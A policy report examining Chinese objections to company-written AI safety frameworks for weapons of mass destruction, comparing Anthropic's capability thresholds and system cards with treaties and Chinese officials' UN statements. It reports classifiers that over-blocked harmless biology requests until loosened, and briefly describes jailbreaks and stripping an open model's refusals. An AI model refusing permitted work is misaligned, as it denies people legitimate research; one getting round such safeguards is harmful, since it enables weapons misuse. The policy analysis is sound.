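# Chinese objections to company-led AI safety frameworks for preventing weapons of mass destruction

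## Company safety frameworks and weapons treaties: how each is meant to work

A company safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. One such ability is helping someone make weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. A model that can tutor a biology student may also be able to guide someone through making a pathogen or a nerve agent. Since 2023, leading American developers have written frameworks to prevent that.

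Chinese officials and scholars object to letting AI developers set the rules for preventing weapons of mass destruction. They hold that rules on dangers this large should come from states, with the United Nations at the centre. They appeal to accountability (someone outside the company should be able to demand reasons and impose consequences), legitimacy (a company has no evident right to make rules that others must live with) and universality (a rule should cover every relevant state and developer). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, argues that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and on how they test them. The dispute is over who should write the rules, and Amodei's claim may well be true whoever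 does.

### The parts of a company safety framework

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic mechanism as a conditional promise, in which the developer commits in advance to adopt specific safety measures if a model crosses a set threshold of dangerous capability. Committing early matters because a company that waits until a model is finished will be weighing safety measures against a launch date.

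Developers first write a threat model, which describes who the attacker would be, what he currently lacks, and what an AI model could supply. From that they derive a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are described in words, without a test score, so someone has to judge whether a model fits the description.

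Testing supplies the evidence for that judgment. With each new model Anthropic publishes a system card, a long technical report on what the model can do and how the company has protected it. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July, the company lists four kinds of evidence:

- automated evaluations, which a computer can run and score
- uplift trials, which compare people who have the model's help with people who do not
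- red teaming, in which outside experts play the attacker
- assessments by third parties

Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training and bases its final decision on the release version and the trend across the earlier snapshots. It skips the most laborious methods, such as uplift trials, for some models that do not advance the state of the art.

If a model reaches the threshold, or might, the developer applies safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards for biological and chemical weapons start with classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations in real time and block dangerous ones. Access controls allow exemptions for vetted users. The company also pays outsiders who find ways around the blocks, gathers intelligence on people who try to get around them, and prepares to respond quickly to new "jailbreaks", which are prompts worded to make a model ignore its restrictions.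 It protects the model's files from theft because a thief could run a stolen copy without these safeguards.

The developer then decides whether to release the model. For Opus 5, Anthropic judged the remaining catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons to be "low but still not negligible" and released it. Sofi (2026) recounts in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required the company to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures before crossing a threshold. Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced that requirement with public goals that Anthropic calls non-binding.

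As the last step, Anthropic publishes a system card for each model and a periodic Risk Report that assesses the danger from all its models together.

Zhang and colleagues explain that since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and that New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. In the European Union, a voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers in all three places now require a framework, but developers still write the thresholds in it.

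### Claude Opus 5.5 as a worked example

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Two of the company's thresholds apply to chemical and biological weapons, and the card for Opus 5 defines both in full.

A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy existing chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new ones, so that a well-resourced team could go from designing an agent to spreading it without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

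In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. It reached these two conclusions in rather different ways.

The CB-1 verdict is more a precaution than a finding. Anthropic conceded in the July card that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold. It had already treated Sonnet 4.6, an older and weaker model, as though it did, and it did the same for stronger ones. The company reasons that the exact answer matters less once the safeguards are in place. This seems sensible as far as it goes, because if Anthropic is wrong about CB-1, the safeguards will block some requests unnecessarily.

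A wrong "no" on CB-2 would be more serious. Anthropic argued that Opus 5.5 fell below this threshold because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model that the company had also placed below it, and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Those weaknesses limit how far the model can replace a scarce expert. This argument depends on the earlier verdicts being right, but when Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June, it called the judgment much less clear than for previous models. It also thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could give significant help to well-resourced attackers.

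Some of the evidence for such a verdict comes from automated tests. For Opus 5, Anthropic used one test on designing RNA sequences and another on predicting how the shell of AAV, a virus common in gene therapy, packages its contents. But *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outside reviewers, pointed to Anthropic's dependence on human-intensive evaluations and said that, to their knowledge, the company had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

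Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card for a still newer model, quotes numerical results from one of the human exercises, in which participants had 16 hours to work on a scientific problem with the model's help. One of the problems concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the submissions from teams using Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, against 8.4 for teams using Opus 5.5. No submission to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 as well, and Mowshowitz agrees. But he complains, fairly, that nobody outside the company can tell what higher number would have changed the decision, because the threshold is written in prose.

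Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological protections it had applied to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Organisations whose legitimate biological research is blocked can apply to a verification programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic also adjusts its safeguards. In August it cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% because too many had fallen on harmless requests, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It still blocked work with both peaceful and hostile uses, such as virology and toxicology.

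Anthropic wrote the thresholds and judged the model against them. It can also rewrite them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy. Outsiders also examined Opus 5.5 before its release, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two of them, Frontier Design and METR. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, studied whether the model would speed up AI research itself, not whether it could help with weapons. It had access to the model for ten business days under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026). METR says that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

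### The treaty route

Governments deal with the same weapons through treaties. States negotiate a prohibition, which is binding under international law on each state that joins. The treaty does not itself impose criminal penalties, so each state has to pass national laws that make the forbidden acts crimes for the people and companies under its authority. Some treaties have an international body that checks whether states comply, and others do not.

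The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Members must also prevent these activities on their territory. The convention has no inspection system, but a state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council.

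The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and required members to declare and destroy their stocks. Its inspecting body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), visits chemical plants as well as military sites. Sofi puts the convention's membership at 193 states.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. Five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) agree not to help others get nuclear weapons and to pursue negotiations on disarmament. All other members agree never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency to show that they are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons.

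UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds all UN members without their having to sign it. States must not support non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also adopt and enforce laws against such attempts, including controls on related materials. A Council committee reviews governments' reports but has no inspectors. Of the four agreements, this one comes closest to the concern behind company frameworks, which is mostly about individuals and small groups rather than armies.

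Radiological weapons, such as "dirty bombs" that scatter radioactive material, have no treaty of their own.

### Why cyber attack sits awkwardly beside these weapons

Company frameworks usually cover cyber attacks as well. The laws, SB 53 and the European Code, also list them alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Zhang and colleagues read China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from the government-backed standards committee TC260, as going further and counting cyber weapons among weapons of mass destruction.

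Cyber attacks are not traditionally counted as weapons of mass destruction. In 1948 a UN commission defined WMD as atomic, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. Cyber attacks can shut down hospitals or power grids, but few so far have killed anyone directly, and they involve no pathogen or chemical precursor for an inspector to count. Cyber attack and defence also draw on the same skill, since a programmer has to find a vulnerability before she can patch it.

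Anthropic lets Opus 5 look for weaknesses in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which attackers request more often. It is more cautious with Opus 5.5 for now, and Help Net Security reports that most cybersecurity tasks now go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic publishes its cyber results in the system card separately from the verdicts on CB-1 and CB-2.

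No treaty bans cyber weapons as the BWC and the CWC ban biological and chemical weapons. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in 2024, but it covers criminal law and police cooperation and does not forbid states to build or keep cyber weapons. This affects the Chinese case because someone who wants states to govern the biological risks of AI can ask to extend an existing treaty, while for cyber attack states would first have to agree on what to ban. Below, "WMD" therefore excludes cyber attack unless a source includes it.

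### A model and a state

A company safety framework covers the developer's own models, while a weapons treaty binds states. Suppose a chemistry graduate asks Opus 5.5 for help with a nerve agent. Anthropic's classifiers should stop the conversation whether or not his government has joined the CWC, but Anthropic's framework does not apply if he turns to another developer's model. The CWC requires member states to make his project a crime whichever model he uses, if any, but it applies to Anthropic only through laws the United States chooses to pass. As Sofi points out, the OPCW cannot compel a private company in San Francisco to submit its model evaluations for outside review or to consult OPCW staff before releasing a new version.

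## What Chinese officials have said, and what they propose instead

In their main policy papers and speeches on AI between October 2023 and September 2026, Chinese officials said that the United Nations should be the "main channel" for governing AI, that a few rich countries should not settle the rules among themselves and, in September 2026, that large technology companies should submit to regulation. They did not reject company safety frameworks for weapons of mass destruction by name. A reader who applies these statements together to such weapons can infer an objection to company frameworks, but whether that inference is fair depends on what each official said and what he was responding to.

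### The policy papers of 2023 and 2025

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), two days later.

In the Initiative, China welcomes companies as partners in governing AI, along with governments, international organisations and individuals. It asks "R&D entities", which would include developers, to make AI more explainable and predictable and to keep it under human control. It also calls for "accountability mechanisms for AI" and a system of tests based on levels of risk, but does not specify who would run the tests or who would be accountable to whom. A developer that tests its own models and publishes the results appears to be doing some of what the Initiative asks for.

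One sentence in the Initiative relates to the concern behind company frameworks. In it, China says that countries should work together to stop terrorists, "extreme forces" and transnational criminal groups from misusing AI. Resolution 1540 is meant to keep WMD from such non-state actors, but the sentence doesn't mention any weapon. The closest link to WMD is procedural. The Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations circulated the Initiative in New York with its *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), which it filed under several General Assembly agenda items, including one on the BWC. Although the filing doesn't change the Initiative's text, it suggests that somebody in the mission saw a connection.

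On binding rules, China asks countries to "gradually establish and improve" laws, in a passage mostly about privacy and data security. It wants international norms and standards based on broad consensus, a gradual approach, and respect for differences between countries' policies. The most ambitious institutional idea in the record is an international institution to govern AI, but China supports only discussions at the UN about setting one up.

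The second paper, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), came out of the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai that Chinese ministries help to organise. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it on 26 July 2025. Most of its 13 points concern development, such as data centres, energy, open-source software, and training for poorer countries. The plan does not mention WMD. Its safety proposals are timely risk assessments, shared information about threats, emergency response, and ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse.

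Companies have a larger part here than in 2023. China wants to "emphasize the role of the industry" in speeding up technical standards for security and ethics, and it encourages AI companies from different countries to learn from each other and cooperate on safety. This is hard to read as an objection to companies helping to write safety rules. Contributing to a standard at the International Organization for Standardization, where national members vote on the result, does differ from a company writing its own policy. China names that organisation and two similar ones as the places for this work, but it does not draw the contrast with company policies.

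The Action Plan also uses the phrase "main channel", in a passage on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024. The stated purpose, in the same sentence, is to help developing countries catch up digitally.

### The UN speeches of autumn 2025

Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, spoke about AI at the UN on two consecutive days in September 2025. According to *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he told the Security Council on the 24th that it was "duty-bound to assist in global AI governance" and to manage non-traditional security risks. Chinese diplomats use that term for dangers other than war between states, such as terrorism and epidemics. Ma also asked countries to support the UN as the main channel for AI governance.

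CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*, relying on a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu, reports Ma's warning that terrorist groups, extremist forces and criminal networks could take up AI, and his call for a joint international response. The ministry's summary omits this warning, which bears more directly on WMD than what the summary includes. Ma also wanted to prevent autonomous weapons that kill without human intervention, but these are not WMD in the usual sense.

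In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, delivered on the 25th, Ma (2025) set out five principles: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, putting people first, and practical action. Under sovereign equality, he said that AI governance "cannot become the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". Under multilateralism, he repeated the main-channel formula and spoke of "gradually building" a framework and standards with broad consensus. His complaint was about rich countries, and he did not mention AI companies or WMD.

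The following month Chinese diplomats addressed the First Committee, the part of the General Assembly that deals with disarmament. *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate* (Shen, 2025) is entirely about weapons of mass destruction other than nuclear ones, and would have been an obvious place for China to say that states, not companies, should control AI's contribution to chemical and biological weapons. But Shen mentioned AI only under chemical weapons, where he supported addressing the challenges of new technologies such as AI and "improving security governance". He then described a workshop on AI that China and the OPCW, the inspecting body of the Chemical Weapons Convention, had held in Shanghai that June.

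Shen was more specific about biological weapons. He called a verification mechanism the most effective way to ensure compliance with the BWC, and he encouraged the convention's working group to agree on measures, "including possible legally binding ones". But to address the misuse of biotechnology, he recommended the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a 2021 code of conduct for scientists, and asked everyone concerned to draw on them voluntarily. Shen, speaking for China, therefore accepted a voluntary code for people who handle pathogens, so any objection China has to voluntary rules for AI developers cannot be that such rules have no place in this field.

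The Chinese delegation to the OPCW raised AI again that autumn in a statement to the organisation's Executive Council, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9“新兴技术”下所作发言*. The delegation said that the workshop had trained 39 people from 28 countries, and that a few countries must not be allowed to monopolise the development and governance of AI.

### Summer and September 2026

On 5 June 2026, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). In July, China submitted a position paper on cyber governance to the first meeting of a new UN body on information technology and international security. The state-run newspaper Global Times (2026) reports that China wants a global standard and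 system for testing how much cybersecurity risk large AI models pose.

This is the closest any Chinese official text comes to the subject of a company safety framework. Companies use these frameworks to test individual models for dangerous abilities, and here China asks for a worldwide way of testing for one such ability, cyber attack. Nobody in Beijing seems to have published an equivalent request about biology or chemistry. China also asks in the paper for international rules on cyberspace that keep up with the times, without specifying whether they should be binding.

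The September statements arose from a dispute with American executives. On 12 September, Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower AI development. He also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and he wanted to keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also called for a slowdown. Asked about this on 14 September, the spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder sound global governance, as Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports.

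Guo was answering a question about an essay that proposed to hold China back, and a Global Times editorial had called that essay a "Cold War playbook" the day before. He said nothing that day about how developers test their models, so his remark does not seem to be a dismissal of the companies' safety warnings or policies.

The next day a reporter asked Guo again about the calls for a slowdown, and about how China assesses the risks of AI. Guo said that no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own, according to the paraphrase in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). This is the remark that comes closest to the subject of this report. He also repeated that China supports the UN as the main channel, and mentioned a new edition of China's domestic AI Safety Governance Framework.

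Guo's claim is about effectiveness. A single company's policy might fail to solve the problem because other developers ignore it, even if the company had every right to adopt it and applied it perfectly. He puts single countries in the same position. The executives he was answering agree with him. Eight days later, Amodei told the Security Council that no leader, company or country could cope alone, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *科技巨头齐聚联合国安理会 警告AI风险并呼吁全球合作*. Since the head of Anthropic makes almost the same claim, Guo's claim is not by itself an objection to what Anthropic does.

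At that Security Council meeting, on 23 September, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, made the most explicit statement about companies in the record. According to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, he said that companies, "especially tech giants", should live up to their responsibilities, help to stop the spread of false information and hateful content, and accept both legal regulation and "oversight by the public".

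The rest of the speech was mostly about states. Fu attacked exclusive "small circles" in technology that force countries to choose sides, and said AI should not become a game for "rich countries and rich people", according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). He defended each state's right to choose its own AI products and asked for more open-source technology, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. He also called for a consensus-based global governance system "as soon as possible", with technical standards, better regulation and emergency response, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026). He does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons in any of these reports.

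Side by side, the texts look like this:

| Text | Companies? | WMD? | Binding rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, October 2023 | Yes, as partners | No, but misuse by terrorists | No treaty; talks on an international institution |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes, as partners and contributors to standards | No | No |
| Ma at the UN, September 2025 | No | No, but misuse by terrorists | No |
| Shen at the First Committee, October 2025 | No | Yes, with AI only under chemical weapons | Possibly for the BWC, not for AI |
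| Position paper on cyber governance, July 2026 | No | No | International rules for cyberspace, legal force unclear |
| Guo, 14 and 15 September 2026 | Yes: no enterprise can solve it alone | No | Domestic law only |
| Fu at the Security Council, 23 September 2026 | Yes: "tech giants" should accept regulation | No | Law for companies; no treaty named |

### What is explicit, what is implied and what readers supply

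Chinese officials' explicit objections are mostly to other governments. They say that a few wealthy countries should not control AI or write its rules, and that the United States misuses national security to keep technology from others. Fu had made the point about a small number of countries at the Security Council in December 2024, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). In *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (2026), Lim Min Zhang of the Straits Times similarly interprets the September statements to mean that Beijing wants an equal seat where states set the standards.

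Fu's phrase about "rich people" also resembles an earlier objection to American export controls. Guo used nearly the same words in January 2025 against controls on exports of AI chips, as reported in Xinhua's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against U.S. AI restrictions*. He cited American technology companies as allies then, because many of them also opposed the controls, though Fu's use of the phrase in 2026 sounds like an attack on Silicon Valley and may partly have been meant as one.

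Two explicit statements do concern companies, Guo's about effectiveness and Fu's about regulation. Fu's is more useful to a critic of company frameworks because it contains the beginning of an accountability objection, that a company subject to law and public oversight is not the final judge of its own conduct. But Fu did not say whose law he meant, and the only specific duties he listed were about misinformation and hate speech. A developer could obey California's SB 53, welcome public scrutiny of its reports, and still write its own thresholds for biological weapons without contradicting anything Fu said.

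If the UN is the main channel for AI governance and no enterprise can solve the problem alone, then company frameworks are at most part of the answer. The Initiative's call for "equal rules for all countries" also implies some dissatisfaction with rules that vary between developers. Sun Xiaobo, then head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, implied something similar in October 2025 when he asked the First Committee to avoid "discriminatory and exclusive standards" for new technologies. These statements are about AI or technology in general. Applying them to WMD requires only a small inference, because if states should share in deciding about AI as a whole, they should presumably share in deciding about its most dangerous uses.

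Readers have to infer the full objection, because no Chinese official draws its conclusion in these texts. Its premises would be roughly that companies should answer to public authority, that states should settle AI's international rules at the UN, and that dangers as grave as biological weapons need verification by someone other than the party concerned. Chinese officials have asserted the first two about AI and something like the third about the BWC. It would be reasonable to conclude from these premises that Anthropic or OpenAI has no business deciding what counts as an acceptable chance of helping someone make a pathogen.

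The arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry keeps a list of the country's official AI papers, titled *Artificial Intelligence Issues*. The list contains seven documents from November 2022 to September 2025, on subjects including ethics, training for developing countries and the military use of AI. None is devoted to WMD or to developers' safety policies.

Oddly, others at the Security Council on 23 September 2026 came much closer to the objection than Fu did. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments "cannot outsource to private companies the first duty of government", which is to protect their people (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Altman said that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. The clearest call that day for states to make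 rules on AI and biological weapons came from Amodei, who heads a company that writes its own rules. He asked for international agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons and for common standards for testing models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

### "Main channel" does not mean treaty

Whether states should deal with AI mainly through the UN is a separate question from whether they should agree to a treaty on it, though readers of Chinese statements often infer the second from the first. A government can support the UN's non-binding work, such as declarations, expert reports and most General Assembly resolutions, while opposing a treaty. It can also want a treaty but negotiate it outside the UN, as the states that banned anti-personnel landmines did in 1997.

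In his October 2025 *Statement at the General Debate by Mr. SUN Xiaobo*, Sun demanded that the states with the largest nuclear arsenals cut them in a "legally-binding manner" and called for a "legally-binding protocol" to the BWC on verification. He did not use the phrase for AI. He said that the lack of rules on new technologies was becoming acute, and that the UN should be the "main platform" for discussions on matters such as the military use of AI. His choice of words probably deserves some weight, because he has since become the ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs, the title under which he gave his *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (Sun, 2026).

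The wording on military AI is even weaker. In June 2026 Shen called for the UN to play an "appropriate role", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). He wanted universal participation and human control of weapons at all times, but in a consensus-based framework, which allows any major power to withhold its agreement.

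China may intend these talks to end in a treaty, although the record contains no call for one. Treaties usually begin as discussions, and a diplomat who demands a binding text before others are ready may frighten them off. China's tone has also become more urgent. In 2023 it wanted a gradual approach, and in 2025 Ma still spoke of building a framework gradually, but in September 2026 Fu wanted a global system as soon as possible, with "institutional mechanisms" for peace and security. The international institution that China was willing to discuss in 2023 might well need a treaty, at least if it were to have any power over states. But the General Assembly can also create bodies by resolution, as it did with the UN's new AI bodies.

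Another route is the Security Council, which can bind every state without a treaty, as it did with Resolution 1540. It could conceivably require states to control dangerous AI models in the same way. China, a permanent member with a veto, supports the non-proliferation system that the resolution belongs to. Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026) reports that Fu stressed multilateralism in March 2026 at a briefing on the committee that oversees the resolution. On AI, however, Ma told the Council in 2025 only that it should "assist" in governing the technology.

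China is more willing to ask for binding measures on the weapons themselves, as Sun did with both nuclear cuts and the BWC protocol. The protocol would give the convention the means of verification it lacks, but the convention deals with biological agents and the states that might make them. Neither Sun nor Shen proposed inspecting AI models or the companies that train them.

China also works outside the main channel. It agreed to talks with the United States on AI in September 2026, and it is setting up an organisation of its own. Fu has also used the phrase "main channel" for more than AI, which makes it less of a commitment. In another Security Council debate, on settling conflicts at a time of rapid technological change, he applied it to the governance of technology as a whole, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad.

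### The bodies China backs

In the Action Plan, China supported two new UN mechanisms, a scientific panel and an intergovernmental dialogue. Ma praised the General Assembly resolution that created them, and both began work in 2026. The most useful description of them is in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. It has a three-year remit and reports every year. Its first report, in July 2026, covered seven areas, including security. The report discussed biosecurity risks, so the panel could in time give states a shared view of how much AI helps people make biological weapons. Much of the detailed evidence on this currently comes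 from the developers.

But the panel only assesses evidence. Its co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise it. That is sensible for scientists, but it means the panel will not tell Anthropic where a capability threshold should lie, or tell a government to set one. According to the report, by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act on it. Chinese officials are right that computing power is concentrated, but their argument about a few rich countries is awkward because China has the second-largest share. By the report's figures, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%.

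The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN member states could take part, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups. No other body in this field has such a wide membership, which is its main attraction for anyone who cares about universality. One of its four themes was "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI".

Tanner and colleagues also record its limits. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Experts who met to discuss the summer's summits saw Geneva as a first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, but some found the discussion abstract and the way forward unclear. Ma had accurately described both mechanisms as platforms for communication, consensus-building and cooperation, which have no power to order a developer to withhold a model.

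In the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack skills and equipment. Most of the other groups put safety first. Chinese statements closely match the governments' priority. In the Action Plan China gives most of its attention to development, and its cooperation with the OPCW on AI has centred on training. The main channel amounts to member states setting the agenda at the UN, so keeping models from helping someone make a nerve agent may not be near the top of that agenda. A supporter of the Chinese position could fairly answer that countries without expertise cannot take part in safety decisions at all, so training has to come first. This is true of some decisions, but putting training first does not help much in the years before the training takes effect.

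The third body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, is China's own project. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Xi promoted it later that year at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

Chinese officials present the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Ma hoped that it and the Global Dialogue would reinforce each other's efforts to spread the benefits of AI and narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. Neither Tanner and colleagues nor Global Times reports that it will have the power to inspect developers, approve their thresholds or settle disputes. It might take on a safety role, since at the same conference the Chinese government's planning agency released an action plan for AI cooperation with "security governance"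 among its eight areas. In Geneva earlier that month, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, had invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. These efforts could eventually lead to outside checks on developers' claims.

China objects that small groups of countries make the rules for AI, but its own organisation starts with 29 members, about 15% of the UN's membership. That is fewer than the 35 countries, led by the United States, that signed a statement on AI cooperation in Washington three weeks earlier. Tanner and colleagues describe the organisation as part of an alternative institutional structure that China wants to build, though officials in Beijing would no doubt say that it supports the UN.

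## The accountability objection: companies write, judge and change their own rules

When Fu Cong told "tech giants" to accept regulation and public oversight, he started an argument that no Chinese official has finished in public. Applied to weapons of mass destruction, it would go roughly like this:

1. Keeping these weapons away from people who would use them is a public duty.
2. Anyone who carries out a public duty must answer to somebody else, who can demand reasons and impose consequences.
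3. A developer under its own company safety framework writes the rules, judges whether it has kept them and can change them, so it answers to nobody of that kind.
4. Therefore a government that leaves the job to company frameworks has not properly discharged the duty.

The claim about public duty is easy to defend, since Resolution 1540 makes states responsible for keeping WMD from non-state actors. But private firms can do much of the work of fulfilling a public duty. Banks screen for terrorist money and chemical plants keep records of their precursors, and few people object, because a regulator or an inspector can check what they do and punish failures. The argument therefore shows only that companies should not have final authority.

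It also puts most of the blame on governments. Anthropic never took over America's obligations under Resolution 1540. If US officials rely on Anthropic's classifiers without checking them, the US government is responsible for that neglect, and a Chinese critic would probably agree.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. Outsiders must be able to observe the conduct (information), and a competent body must be able to demand a justification (debate) and impose consequences (judgment). AI developers do much better on information than on judgment.

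### Lu Chuanying's different complaint

Chinese scholars have also written about the accountability of those who misuse AI, rather than of the companies that develop it. Lu Chuanying (2026), a professor at Tongji University, wrote the opening chapter of *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy on the misuse of AI by non-state actors. He argues that misusers usually combine tools from several places, such as open models, commercial platforms, anonymous communities and black markets, so the authorities cannot quickly establish who was responsible for each step. As a result, he writes, misusers are seldom punished, and the threat of punishment deters them less.

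Suppose a man downloads an open-weight model, rents computing power to remove its refusals, gets advice on an anonymous forum and buys a precursor from an unlicensed seller. The developer can cite its licence terms, the cloud company can cite its customer's privacy, and nobody knows who runs the forum. Lu adds that the victim's government and international bodies pay for the damage, and that people who misuse models can work from countries with weak enforcement.

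Lu complains that people who misuse AI escape and that institutions cannot reach them. He does not object to companies writing their own safety policies. A good company framework would help with his problem, because a developer that monitors its users can tell investigators who asked for what. He wants joint testing of frontier models and mutual recognition of testing standards, partly to make accountability more transparent. He also wants binding international rules inspired by the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

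Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, discusses open-weight models in the same collection. She reports the view that once a developer has released a model's files, it can no longer see what people do with them, which makes responsibility harder to assign. But she also warns that closed models concentrate power in a few technology giants. She wants developers to test how non-experts could misuse an open-weight model, and to bring in outside specialists, before releasing it. She does not suggest that companies should stop judging their own models.

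Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at the centre, comes closer to the idea of a public duty. He writes that the nuclear non-proliferation system made each state answer for the research institutes, companies and individuals on its territory. He doubts that governments can simply copy this for AI, which is cheap, commercial and widely available. Still, his account explains why a company's good behaviour would not be enough for someone trained in arms control, since in that system other governments hold the state responsible for what the company does.

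### Anthropic's record as author, judge and amender

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good case for testing whether developers answer to nobody, because it was the first framework of its kind and the company has kept a public log of changes. In the log, Anthropic (2026) reports that during the policy's first year it finished one round of evaluations three days late and ran some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

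Anthropic set a deadline, missed it by three days, excused itself and then extended the deadline, and no one else had to agree at any point. A regulator might well have made the same decisions, since three days hardly matter and a longer interval allows better tests. Anthropic also volunteered the information.

Anthropic made a more consequential change on 14 May 2025, when it narrowed the security standard that protects a model's files so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

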